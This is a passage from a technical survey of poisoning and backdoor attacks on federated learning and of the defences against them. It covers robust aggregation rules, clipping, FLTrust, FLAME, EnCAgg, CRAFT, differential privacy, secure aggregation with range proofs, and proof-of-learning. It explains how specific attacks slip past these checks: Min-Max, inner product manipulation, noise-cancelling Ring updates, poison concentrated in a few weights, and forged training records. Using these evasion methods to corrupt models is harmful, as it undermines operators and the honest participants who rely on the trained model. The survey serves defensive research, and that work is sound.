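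*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) and *Detectability without Interference* (2026) continue the work on audits from a single training run. The second paper is about canary design.

### What a trace can and cannot prove

A model can retain a measurable trace of canaries, even though these vectors aren't computed from data. This partly answers the objection that memorisation measures don't fit fabricated updates. PoisonedFL uses the same effect to check whether its updates are getting past the defence.

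However, a trace doesn't show that a participant did harm. The 1,000 canaries were detectable but left accuracy almost unchanged. A single fabricated update could do far more damage by moving the model in a direction that strongly affects its behavior, and might still have a smaller cosine with the final model.

A trace doesn't identify the sender either. The auditor must already have the vector to test for it, and two participants who send the same vector leave the same trace. The calculation of chance also assumes that nobody used the model to choose the vector. Honest updates violate this assumption because they are gradients of the model and tend to point in the direction training is already going. An honest update that the server lost before averaging, or a free-rider's copy of the model's last change, would probably still have a high cosine with the final model. An auditor who finds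 a cosine of 0.01 can therefore conclude that the sender moved the model in that direction if the vector was a random canary, but not if it was a stored update.

### Comparing the current model with older ones

*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure called Memorization Discrepancy, which sounds as though it might fill this gap. It targets attackers who feed slightly altered pictures into a model that learns from a continuous stream of data. The pictures do little visible damage at first, but they prepare the model so that one final batch makes its accuracy collapse.

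The defender runs each incoming picture through the current model and a copy saved k training passes earlier, then measures how much their predictions differ. Zhu and colleagues mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for this. Suppose there are two classes and the older model gives a picture probabilities of 70% and 30%. The divergence is 0.15 if the current model gives 90% and 10%, and 0.34 if it gives 30% and 70%.

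The measure works because the attacker designs each picture for the current model and ignores older models. In experiments on CIFAR-10, clean and poisoned pictures were hard to distinguish by the model's recent behaviour alone. Going back further raised the discrepancy for both, but considerably more for the poisoned ones. The discrepancy for pictures of house numbers, which were merely unfamiliar to the model, depended less on k than the discrepancy for poisoned pictures did.

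Memorization Discrepancy requires running a picture through both an older model and the current one. A federated server has the older models but not the pictures, and a fabricated update may not come from any picture. The measure is therefore suited to poisoned data from an attacker who adapts, rather than to fabricated updates.

### Influence on what other people's data reveal

Loss and accuracy don't capture every effect a participant can have. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, FedPoisonMIA, that makes it easier to find out whether an honest participant trained on a particular record. For instance, a hospital might learn whether another hospital's data include a certain patient.

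The attacker takes a record it wants to test, gives it a wrong label and computes the gradient. Updating the model with this gradient raises the loss on the correct label. If an honest participant holds the same record with its correct label, that participant's updates push the loss back down. The attacker then checks whether the model still classifies the record correctly, and if so concludes that another participant holds it.

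To hide the attack, it sends

α × (gradient of the mislabelled records) + (gradient of ordinary records).

It chooses the ordinary records and the multiplier α to point its update as far from the honest ones as possible, while keeping the update's angle with each honest update no larger than the largest angle between any two honest updates.

The attacker raises the memorisation score of another participant's record. Suppose a model classifies the record correctly 99% of the time when it was in the training data and 98% of the time when it wasn't, which gives a score of 0.01. If the attacker lowers the second figure to 20% while honest training keeps the first at 95%, the score rises to 0.75. The fabricated update has no memorisation score of its own, but it makes the honest participant's data far easier to detect. An auditor who measured only the attacker's influence on overall accuracy would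 probably miss this.

On CIFAR-10, with similar data for all participants and updates combined by a plain mean, Mo and colleagues correctly determined whether a record was in the training data for 91.3% of records, compared with 58% for an attacker who only observed the model. Using the median instead reduced the attack's accuracy to 75.3%, and their own aggregation rule, which discards the updates at the largest angles to the rest, reduced it to 71.3%. On Texas hospital records, the attack's accuracy was 89.7% with a plain mean and 80.3% with their rule.

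These figures come from the attacker's best round, which a real attacker couldn't identify without already knowing the answers. The main tests also let the attacker see all honest updates. When it saw only the updates of participants it controlled, accuracy on the hospital records was 3 to 9 points lower. With a single attacker, accuracy fell as the federation grew from 8 participants to 30, so the danger seems greatest for small groups of institutions.

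### Undoing a fabricated update

Subtracting an identified attacker's updates from the final model doesn't restore the model that honest training would have produced, because honest participants computed their own updates on the poisoned model. The operator could go back to an earlier version, but may not know when the attack began. Training again from the start without the attacker solves both problems but requires another full run.

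Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, reduce that cost by letting the server imitate the honest participants. During the original run, the server stores the shared model and every participant's update from each round. After removing the attackers it starts again with a new model and estimates what each remaining participant would send:

estimated update = stored update + H × (recovered model − stored model).

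H describes how the participant's gradient changes as the weights change, and the server approximates H from rounds in which it has real updates. Suppose the participant sent a gradient of 0.5 when the weight was 2.0. If the weight is 1.8 during recovery and H is 1.5, the server estimates the participant's gradient as 0.5 + 1.5 × (1.8 − 2.0) = 0.2.

Errors build up over many rounds, so the server requests real updates from participants in the first and last few rounds and at regular intervals in between. It also requests them whenever an estimate is suspiciously large. If there are 2,000 rounds and the server requests real updates in the first 20, the last five and one in every 20 in between, a participant would compute 123 updates instead of 2,000, not counting those requested because of suspicious estimates.

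In a test on handwritten digits under the trimmed mean, 40 malicious participants had planted a backdoor that worked every time. Both *FedRecover* and complete retraining cut its success rate to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on ordinary digits, and *FedRecover* saved the participants 88% of the work. Cao and colleagues report that *FedRecover* also matched retraining when the list of attackers contained some mistakes. But their proof that the recovered model stays close to the retrained one assumes a complete list of attackers, a plain mean and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

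General methods for making a model forget data, known as machine unlearning, suit this problem less well. Some need the participants' private examples. Another method is to train several models on different groups of participants and retrain only the models whose groups contained the unwanted data. If 100 participants form ten random groups of ten and 40 of them are attackers, the chance that even one group is free of attackers is below 5%, so the operator would almost certainly have to retrain every model.

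*FedRecover* avoids this but needs a lot of storage. If a model has a million four-byte weights, 100 participants produce 800 gigabytes of updates over 2,000 rounds. At that model size, the 19.5 million updates in the Gboard run for Japanese would have taken up 78 terabytes. Most of those phones took part only a few times, so the server would also have little history to estimate their behaviour from.

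Storing individual updates also gives up the privacy that comes from discarding them or using secure aggregation. An operator that wants to keep that privacy has to retrain without the attackers, which requires some other way to identify them and enough honest participants who return to repeat the work.

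## Whether the server can limit the damage by robust aggregation

Undoing an attack after training takes a lot of computation, so most defences are meant to limit the damage in each round. They replace the plain mean of the updates with a rule that shrinks or ignores suspicious ones. The server can apply most of these rules without any data of its own, but it needs access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

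### Three rules on seven updates

Suppose seven participants train a model with one weight. Five are honest and send 0, 0.4, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.8, which average 1. The two attackers send −19 and 0.6. The plain mean of all seven values is about −1.91, so the weight moves in the wrong direction.

The coordinate-wise median sorts the values for each weight and takes the middle one. Here the sorted values are −19, 0, 0.4, 0.6, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.8, and the median is 0.6. The trimmed mean drops the same number of values from each end. If there may be up to two attackers, the server drops two values from each end and averages the remaining 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2, which gives 0.73.

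Krum, which comes from Blanchard and colleagues, keeps a single update. It scores each one by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of updates and f the number of attackers the server expects. With seven updates and two attackers, it counts three neighbours. The nearest neighbours of 0.6 are 0.4, 0 and 1.2, so its score is

0.04 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.76.

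The lowest-scoring honest updates, 0.4 and 1.2, have scores of 0.84 and 0.88, while −19 scores more than 1,100. Krum picks 0.6, which has the lowest score of all.

All three rules discard the −19, but the median and Krum return the other attacker's less extreme value. Still, whatever the two attackers send, the median stays between 0.4 and 1.6, so the model moves in the right direction. This limit depends on the honest values being close together. If the honest participants had sent −2, −1, 1, 3 and 4, which also average 1, the attackers could have pulled the median down to −1.

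Each aggregation rule tolerates a limited number of attackers. According to the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, Krum needs more than 2f + 2 participants to tolerate f attackers, and Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3. For two attackers, the minimum is seven participants with Krum and eleven with Bulyan.

Robust rules can also harm the model when nobody attacks. Suppose three honest participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) because each has data about a different thing. The mean is 1/3 in every entry, but the median is 0, so the model learns nothing. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, trained a CIFAR-10 model without attackers and reached 82.0% accuracy with a plain mean, 81.2% with the trimmed mean, 73.5% with Krum and 62.1% with the median.

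### Clipping and the use of history

Clipping shortens any update that exceeds a limit M and leaves its direction alone. The server divides each update by

max(1, length/M)

and then takes the mean. With M = 2, the −19 in the example becomes −2 and the mean is 0.51. The server doesn't have to know how many attackers there are, but it has to choose M well. A loose limit leaves attackers room, while a tight one shortens honest updates too, and their typical length changes during training.

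Centred clipping, by Sai Praneeth Karimireddy and colleagues, measures each update's distance from the previous round's result instead of from zero. If v is the previous result, xᵢ is the update from participant i and τ is the limit, the new result is

v + (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

Suppose v = 0.9 and τ = 1 in the example. The −19 is 19.9 below v, so it counts as only 1 below, and the result is 0.79. This assumes that v, the previous result, was sound. If an attacker has already shifted v, the server clips values around the wrong point.

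The method also asks participants to send momentum, a running average of their gradients over many rounds, instead of the latest gradient. If the old average keeps a weight of 0.9 in each round, random variation between batches eventually shrinks to about 23% of its original size. An attacker using *A Little Is Enough* who could shift the result by 1.43 standard deviations can then shift it by only about 0.33 times the original standard deviation. Momentum doesn't shrink lasting differences between participants' data, so attackers can still hide their changes among those differences.

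FLDetector looks for participants whose updates over several rounds don't fit their earlier behaviour, according to *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026). This requires the server to see the same participants repeatedly. Ten hospitals that take part in every round leave a long record, but the phones in the Gboard run took part only a few times each.

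FoolsGold also uses history, penalising participants whose accumulated updates are too similar. It assumes that honest participants have varied data, while one attacker's many accounts send similar updates. When honest participants have similar data, the method may penalise them instead.

### A trusted update for comparison

FLTrust gives the server a small clean dataset, which the server uses to compute its own update g₀ in each round. Each participant's update then goes through three steps.

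1. The server computes the cosine of the angle between the update and g₀. This is the participant's trust score, with negative values replaced by zero.
2. It rescales the update to the length of g₀.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score.

Suppose g₀ is (2, 0). An honest participant sends (3, 4), which scores 0.6, and the server rescales it to (1.2, 1.6). One attacker sends (−19, 0), which points the opposite way from g₀ and scores zero. Another sends (8, −6), which scores 0.8, and the server rescales it to (1.6, −1.2). The average weighted by score is (1.43, 0).

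The second attacker has cancelled everything the honest participant contributed beyond what the server's clean data already provided, and has received a higher trust score. FLTrust protects what the model can learn from the clean data, but it gives less protection to anything the model can learn only from the participants' data, which is usually why the organisation wanted their help.

### Clustering

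FLAME groups updates by direction and keeps the group it classifies as honest. It then shortens any remaining update longer than the median and adds random noise to the model to weaken any backdoor that is left. If the remaining updates have lengths 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.2 and 5, the last two shrink to 1. The server doesn't have to set a fixed length limit, but FLAME relies on most participants being honest and sending updates that point in similar directions.

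Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out that honest updates may be scattered enough to look like outliers, while coordinated attackers can form a dense group that looks honest. Some aggregation methods always divide the updates into two groups and discard the smaller one, which discards honest updates in any round without attackers.

### Limits that apply to every rule

No rule can identify a dishonest majority from the updates alone. If six of ten participants send −1 and four send +1, the server receives the same numbers whether the six are attackers or the four are. The server needs outside information, such as the clean dataset FLTrust uses, and even that may not be enough. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues made 60% of participants malicious in a CIFAR-10 experiment, FLTrust kept accuracy at 79.4% against an attack adapted from news recommendation, but accuracy fell to 20.2% under *A Little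 Is Enough* and 19.0% under Min-Max.

Even a small minority sets a limit on accuracy when honest data differ. Suppose eight participants send 0 and two send 5. If everyone is honest, the right answer is 1. If the last two are attackers, it is 0. The server can't tell which is true and has to give one answer for both, so in one case it will be wrong by at least 0.5. More generally, if a rule must cope with any attacker share up to α, and a share α of the updates lies at a distance D from the rest, then

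worst error ≥ α × D/2.

Here α is 0.2 and D is 5. A better rule can't get below this limit, because the updates don't contain the missing information. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a limit for personalised learning that also rises with the attacker share and with the distance between honest participants.

Large models add another difficulty. Suppose the honest values for each of a million weights have a standard deviation of 0.001. Moving one weight by 0.001 is unremarkable, but moving all of them by that amount changes the update by

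0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1.

A typical honest update is a distance of about 1 from the honest mean. If that mean has length less than 1, an attacker can submit an update pointing in the opposite direction without standing out, as the Min-Max attack does.

An aggregation rule can therefore guarantee that its output is close to the mean of the honest updates and still return an update that undoes training. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this, inner product manipulation, in which each attacker sends a negative multiple of the sum of the honest updates.

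The attacker can also put the whole change into a few weights. Moving 100 of the million weights by 0.05 each adds a distance of only 0.5, which would hardly affect Krum's selection, even though each of those weights has moved by 50 standard deviations. A median would filter out such values. Bulyan applies a trimmed mean after Krum's selection for this reason, but many defences use only one kind of check. Guo and colleagues report that their method, which concentrates the poison in a small part of the network, got existing attacks past eight recent defences and on average more than doubled the error rate.

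### Small steps over many rounds

Most rules judge one round at a time, and a harmless shift in one round can become a large one if it repeats. Suppose the server limits updates to length 1 and averages 1,000 of them per round. Ten attackers who all push in the same direction move the model by

10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01

in each round. After 500 rounds, the drift can reach 5, although no update ever exceeded the limit.

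As with the rare-input backdoors, the drift goes that far only if honest training doesn't counteract it. Centred clipping uses information from earlier rounds, but an attacker who changes its updates slowly enough moves the centre with them.

### Differential privacy as a limit on any update

The length limit and noise of differentially private training can also protect against poisoning, because a model that barely depends on any one participant is hard for any one participant to poison. If the guarantee covers whole participants and not single examples, then for any set of possible outcomes,

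P(outcome with the participant) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the participant) + δ,

where ε sets the strength of the guarantee and δ is a small allowance for failure. The formula makes no assumption about where the update came from. It covers honest gradients, poisoned data and fabricated vectors alike, as long as the server itself enforces the length limit and adds the noise.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* calls this defence both strong and weak. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker's goal, even if the attacker chooses each update after seeing the results of earlier rounds. But the noise can make the model worse, and the protection depends on limiting how much the attacker controls.

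The second weakness is severe for groups. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) gives the standard rule for k participants, which replaces ε with kε and multiplies δ by

(1 − e^(kε))/(1 − e^ε).

At ε = 1, ignoring δ, a single attacker can make a bad outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, and ten attackers can make it at most e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely. Ten attackers could therefore raise a one-in-a-million chance to 2.2%, and a δ of one in a million could add another 1.3 percentage points. If the original chance was one in a thousand, the bound for ten attackers exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

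A smaller ε helps, but it requires the server to add much more noise. At ε = 0.1, ten attackers get only the factor of 2.7 that one attacker gets at ε = 1. For 3,550 phones, which would be 0.01% of the Japanese Gboard population, the factor at ε = 1 has more than 1,500 digits. Length limits may still reduce the damage in such a network, but the privacy guarantee doesn't prove it.

CRFL offers a more direct certificate. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the server limits the size of the model's weights and adds noise to them during training. It then predicts by randomised smoothing, in which many noisy copies of the model vote on the answer. If the winning class is far enough ahead, a backdoor that changes the weights by no more than a certain amount can't have changed the result.

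Attacks can exceed that limit. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, attacks meant to produce a chosen wrong answer succeeded 76.0% of the time against CRFL on handwritten digits, compared with 76.7% under a plain mean. On CIFAR-10 they succeeded 63.4% of the time against CRFL and 57.9% under a plain mean. The certificate applies only to smaller attacks, so these results don't contradict it, but they suggest that it covers few of the attacks in common use.

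### Noise that hides an attacker

In some systems, participants add noise to their updates for privacy before sending them. A filter must then accept noisy updates, which makes fabricated ones harder to detect. Hossain, Badsha and colleagues argue in *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning* (2025) that this noise can give attackers a new way to submit fabricated updates.

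Suppose each of 1,000 participants adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to a weight. A shift of 0.3 in any one update looks like noise. But the noise mostly cancels in the mean, leaving a standard deviation of about 0.016, while 100 attackers who each add 0.3 move the mean by 0.03. The server couldn't see the effect in any single update, and could see it in the mean only if it knew what the mean should have been.

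Adding differential privacy noise makes an attacker harder to detect but usually weakens the backdoor. *Backdoor Attack on Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Li and Sun, 2026) describes Ring, an attack designed to avoid this trade-off. The attackers coordinate their noise so that each update looks normal but the noise cancels when the server adds the updates. For example, if s is the backdoor update and r is random noise, one attacker could send s + r and another s − r, which sum to 2s. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) is the full paper on Ring.

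An attack of this kind undermines the common expectation that privacy noise makes a system harder to poison. It doesn't contradict the mathematics of differential privacy, because the guarantee is much weaker for a group than for one person.

### The 2025 benchmark

Researchers usually test a new defence on data and attacks they choose themselves. Raj and colleagues complain that the resulting differences between tests make it hard to compare methods or judge their practical relevance. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They trained with either one local step per round or several, and gave participants either similar or heterogeneous data, for a total of 2,040 combinations.

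In the table below, accuracy is averaged over eight gradient attacks, both datasets and both procedures. Attack success is averaged over seven attacks that try to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. These mostly use poisoned data, and some also alter training or enlarge the update. DnC, introduced in the same paper as the Min-Max attack, finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those that lie furthest along it.

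| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, heterogeneous data | Attack success, digits | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 66.8% | 52.9% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Median | 80.2% | 61.0% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 68.6% | 52.3% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Krum | 70.5% | 48.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| DnC | 86.1% | 67.1% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 84.2% | 79.8% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
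| FLAME | 82.6% | 61.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

FLTrust was the only one of the 17 defences to stay near 80% accuracy with heterogeneous data, but it had a server dataset drawn from the same distribution as the participants' data, which a real operator may not have. Krum did worse than the plain mean on heterogeneous data but was among the best at stopping targeted attacks. The choice of rule might therefore depend on whether an operator is more worried about backdoors or a ruined model.

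Clipping alone barely affected the targeted attacks, which succeeded 75.6% of the time on digits and 54.5% on CIFAR-10. A tight limit on update length had almost completely stopped a digit backdoor in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, but that attacker relied on an enlarged update. Many of the benchmark's attacks can work with updates of ordinary length.

When the number of attackers in the digit test rose from 5 to 24 out of 50, average accuracy under gradient attacks fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but by only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. However, DnC took 735 times as long to compute as a plain mean, while most of the simpler statistical rules, such as the median and Krum, took 15 to 53 times as long.

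The ranking provides little evidence of how well the defences resist attackers who know the defence. Of the attacks tested, only the one by Fang and colleagues is tailored to a particular aggregation rule, and the benchmark used the version for Krum. On average, it was among the three most damaging gradient attacks, along with random noise and reversed signs. The benchmark included no attacks designed against the other defences. It also left out PoisonedFL, which had defeated FLTrust on CIFAR-10 in tests by PoisonedFL's designers.

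### A filter that knows a few honest participants

EnCAgg, a method by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, starts from a few participants that the server knows to be honest. The number of attackers can change between rounds, and attackers may sometimes behave well to gain trust. A round proceeds as follows.

1. The server finds the two directions in which the updates vary most and reduces each update to its position along those two.
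2. It uses the distance between two known honest updates as a radius and groups updates that lie close together.
3. It keeps the group that contains those two updates or lies nearest to them, but drops any member more than three radii from every known honest update. It also keeps isolated updates for a second look.
4. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group. The server repeats the grouping with these points included, so that they can connect isolated honest updates to the group.
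5. The server discards the artificial points and averages the original, full-length updates that remain.

With 10% of participants malicious, EnCAgg kept CIFAR-10 accuracy between 80.6% and 81.9% under three attacks. With 60% malicious, its accuracy was still at least 80.4%, while every other method except FLTrust fell below 20% under all three. EnCAgg relies on knowing that some participants are honest, but the comparison omits the simplest baseline that uses this knowledge, which is to average only those participants' updates. It therefore isn't clear how much accuracy EnCAgg gains by filtering and including updates from the other participants.

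An attacker who knows the method can make an update look normal in the two chosen directions and hide the poison in all the rest. The researchers prove a limit on how far an accepted update g can then be from an honest update h:

‖g − h‖² ≤ (γR)² + 2(n − 1)(d − 2)λ₂.

The first term, where R is the radius and γ is 3, limits the distance in the two directions the server examines. The second term covers the directions it ignores, where n is the number of updates, d is the number of weights and λ₂ is the variance along the second examined direction. With 20 updates, a million weights and λ₂ = 0.01, the second term is about 380,000. This is far too high, because 20 updates can differ in at most 19 independent directions. Excluding the two the server examines leaves 17 that the attacker can still use, and replacing d − 2 with 17 reduces the term to about 6.5.

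Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested an attacker with full knowledge of the aggregation rule and the honest updates. With EnCAgg, the model's accuracy was 97.5% when 10% of participants were malicious and 94.7% when 60% were. They don't name the dataset, but it was probably handwritten digits, because the figures are too high for their CIFAR-10 model.

The 10% test is little evidence for EnCAgg because the attack was weak. Accuracy was 95.5% even under a plain mean, which lets every malicious update through. At 60%, accuracy under the plain mean fell to 73.1%, so EnCAgg did block some of the attack, but the news-recommendation attack had reduced plain-mean accuracy to 12.7% on digits with the same share of attackers. An attacker who searched harder for harmful updates in the ignored directions might do more damage.

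### Compression as a test of honesty

Participants often compress updates to save bandwidth. Shome and Eiers use compression to look for fabricated updates, because they expect an update produced by an attack formula to compress differently from one produced by training. Their method, CRAFT, adjusts the updates to a common scale, compresses and decompresses each one, and records a "compression footprint" of five numbers: two measures of the error this introduces, the change in direction, the change in the share of near-zero entries, and the reduction in size.

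The server looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of the footprints and measures how far each participant is from its centre. If x is that distance divided by the region's radius, the participant's trust is

1/(1 + (2x)⁴).

A participant's trust is 1 at the centre, 0.5 halfway to the edge, 0.06 at the edge and 0.004 at twice that distance. The server then takes a median of the original updates in which trusted participants count for more. This requires an honest majority, but the server doesn't need to know how many attackers there are.

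Shome and Eiers tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, clothing images and shopping records, with 9 of 25 participants malicious. CRAFT had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best method in the rest. DnC was never more than 3.7 points behind the best, although it had to be given the number of attackers. The older rules were much less consistent. Krum left the clothing model at 10% accuracy under Min-Max, no better than guessing, but did best of all against PoisonedFL on CIFAR-10, with 57.4%. This is another result that is hard to reconcile with the tests by PoisonedFL's designers, in which the related Multi-Krum failed completely.

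In the main tests, all participants had similar data. When Shome and Eiers made the data vary more between participants, the footprints of honest participants and Min-Max attackers moved closer together. The attackers' share of the total trust rose from 0.28% to 1.21%, still far below the 36% they would have had in a plain mean.

CRAFT was also tested against an attacker who knew the defence but could adjust only the strength of the attack. The attacker used inner product manipulation and ran the whole defence in advance to find the most damaging strength. Tuning the strength made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and shopping records. On clothing images, accuracy fell further, and the attackers' share of the trust occasionally jumped, though it stayed below 36%.

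A more determined attacker could change the shape of the update as well as its strength. The compressor is public software, and the footprint has only five numbers, while the update may have millions. An attacker with a good estimate of the honest updates could search for a harmful vector whose five numbers look ordinary, much as Min-Max searches for one at an ordinary distance from the honest updates. Shome and Eiers argue that an update strong enough to do damage will tend to change the footprint, but their proof assumes that honest and malicious footprints form separate groups, and an attacker who knows the method would try to make those groups overlap.

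## Whether proof of honest computation would stop these attacks

Most filters have to read each participant's update, but many operators don't want the server to be able to, because gradient inversion can reconstruct the pictures or messages behind an update. This is one reason to use secure aggregation. A participant could instead keep its update hidden and prove something about it. The proof might establish only that the update's norm is within a set limit. A much stronger proof would establish that the participant computed the update by running the prescribed training on its own data.

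### How secure aggregation hides an attacker

In the usual form of secure aggregation, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B are honest and have updates of 1, while C wants to send −19. A and B share the number 40, A and C share 15, and B and C share 8. The server receives

A: 1 + 40 − 15 = 26
B: 1 − 40 + 8 = −31
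C: −19 + 15 − 8 = −12.

The random numbers cancel in the sum, which is −17. C's message looks less extreme than B's, and the median of the three messages is meaningless.

In *EIFFeL*, Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021) describe this as a conflict between the participants' interest in privacy and the server's interest in well-formed updates. Plain secure aggregation doesn't resolve this conflict. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) states that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and can't prevent adversarial updates. The original protocol also doesn't guarantee a correct sum. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) point out in *RoFL* that a participant can make the server compute an arbitrary result by using inconsistent random numbers.

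### Proving that a hidden update is small

In RoFL, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, each participant sends a commitment to every entry of its update. A commitment fixes a number without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. For an entry w and a random number r, it is

g^w × h^r,

where g and h are public values chosen so that nobody can feasibly work backwards to w. Multiplying the participants' commitments adds their exponents, which gives the server a commitment to the sum. The server learns the total of the random numbers, removes it, and finds the summed entry by searching a small range.

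Each participant also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A range proof shows that a hidden number lies between certain limits. For example, a participant can prove that the number fits in eight bits, and so lies between 0 and 255.

To limit the length of the whole update, the participant commits to the square of each entry and proves that the squares add up to less than the limit. Each entry needs its own limit too, because the arithmetic wraps around at a very large number. If it wrapped around at 101, the squares of the update (10, 1) would add up to 101, which counts as 0 and would satisfy any limit.

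The server has to set the limit on update length without seeing the updates. Lycklama and colleagues let participants report the lengths of their own updates, then set the limit at 1.5 times the median. A few liars can barely move the median, so nobody has to prove the reported length.

The proofs take much more computation than the aggregation. For an update with 262,000 entries, a participant with a fast machine needed about 155 seconds, and one with a weaker machine needed about 500. The server needed about 20 seconds per participant. In a complete CIFAR-10 run with 48 participants and a network of 273,000 weights, a round took 21 seconds with plain secure aggregation and would have taken an estimated 2,250 seconds with full-length proofs. Compressing each update to 40,000 numbers reduced this to 208 seconds, but accuracy fell from 86% to 82%.

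A version that needs less computation limits only the individual entries and checks a random sample of them, which the server picks after the participant has committed. If at least 0.5% of the entries exceed the limit, about 3,700 checks will miss them all at most once in 100 million attempts. With this version, the CIFAR-10 round took 131 seconds. But in a model with a million weights, an attacker who puts oversized values into only 100 entries would escape the same number of checks 69% of the time.

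Lycklama and colleagues think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) disagree in *ACORN*, rejecting a similar random check in another system because an attacker can corrupt a model by changing one or a few entries by a large amount. This is plausible, since the attacker can make the unchecked entries enormous if nothing limits their size.

### Letting participants check one another

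EIFFeL, by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, supports more kinds of check. Each participant splits its update into pieces and sends one to every other participant. A small group can't reconstruct the update from its pieces, but the participants can jointly verify a proof about it. The server then adds up only the updates that passed. The check can be any calculation on a single update that uses public settings, such as its distance from an update computed on public data. It can't be a median or Krum, because both compare participants' updates with one another. An older system, BREA, can run Multi-Krum, but it reveals the distances between updates and was 18.5 times slower than EIFFeL with 250 participants.

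With 100 participants, ten of them malicious, EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds per round on handwritten digits and 20.5 seconds on CIFAR-10. These times depend on heavy compression. The CIFAR-10 network had 273,000 weights, but the participants projected each update to 10,000 numbers, which reduced accuracy by about 7%. Each participant still transferred 132 megabytes per round. EIFFeL also requires that fewer than a third of the participants are malicious.

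Bell and colleagues designed their ACORN systems mainly to reduce this traffic. The systems pack many entries into one encrypted message and commit to a whole vector with 256 bits. On an ordinary laptop, a participant can prove in under 80 seconds that 250,000 entries are within limits. The table gives their comparison for updates of 262,144 entries and 1,000 participants, up to 5% of whom may misbehave.

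| System | Data per participant | When an update is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 705 KB | The server can inspect it |
| Secure aggregation alone | 1,030 KB | Nobody notices |
| RoFL | More than 51 MB | The round fails |
| EIFFeL | 240 GB (extrapolated) | The server leaves it out |
| ACORN-detect | 1,032 KB | The round fails |
| ACORN-robust | 1,350 KB | The server leaves it out |

The last column matters because an attacker who can make rounds fail can stop training without getting a bad update accepted. ACORN-robust avoids this, but it needs more rounds of messages as the federation grows. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) counts 9 to 13 message rounds for 1,000 participants, and the server has to wait for slow phones in each one. Armadillo's own system always needs three, at about 1.6 times the computation for each participant.

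### Harmful updates within the limit

Ma and colleagues say that an attacker in their system can still misreport its values, but only within the permitted range. A range proof rejects −19 when the limit is 2 but accepts a fabricated −2, so it doesn't show that any training took place.

Lycklama and colleagues tested which backdoors this still allows. With a suitable limit, a single attacker among the 30 or 40 participants in each round could not plant a backdoor on common inputs, such as ordinary 7s or green cars. On digits, the attack's success rate stayed close to zero until attackers made up more than 6.6% of each round, and it was above half when they made up 26.7%. Rare inputs were much easier to attack. A single attacker present in every round made the model misread European-style 7s half the time after 75 rounds, and mislabel Southwest planes half the time after 500.

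The same experiments compared fabricated updates with poisoned data under the same length limit. Poisoned data achieved at least 60% of the success rate of fabricated updates on common inputs, and at least half on rare inputs. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a length limit can leave an attacker little better off than someone who trains honestly on bad data. This understates how large the gap could be, because a backdoor that works 30% of the time instead of 50% would still fit the 60% figure. But the comparison shows roughly how much a proof of honest training could add against backdoors once a length limit is in place.

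A valid proof also doesn't show how many accounts one person controls. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests group signatures, which let a server recognise two submissions from the same member without learning who the member is. This prevents one member from submitting twice but doesn't help if one person has enrolled as several members.

### Replaying a training record

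Proof-of-learning checks the training itself. The trainer saves the weights at intervals, along with the data used between them. A verifier repeats some of the steps to check that each saved model leads to the next. The verifier has to tolerate small differences because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. It also has to see the data, so the method can't be used on phones whose data must stay private unless the participants trust the verifier.

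*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) mainly addresses people who claim a model they didn't train. It counts a false record as a successful forgery only if producing it takes less computation than honest training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) shows how to produce such forgeries. The forger invents a short series of intermediate models, then, for each neighbouring pair, adjusts some data until training on that data turns one model into the next.

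The forgery is easy in linear regression with one weight. Suppose someone steals a finished model whose weight is 5 and claims to have trained it from 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The thief can make up an example with input 1 and label 50, which gives a gradient of −50, so one step moves the weight from 0 to 5. A verifier who repeats the step will get the same result.

The original scheme checks the largest steps first, which would expose a record assembled from unrelated pieces. This check doesn't help here, because the large step is arithmetically correct. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes one version of the attack in which the attacker trains honestly for a short time and then covers the remaining distance with a single step on synthetic data.

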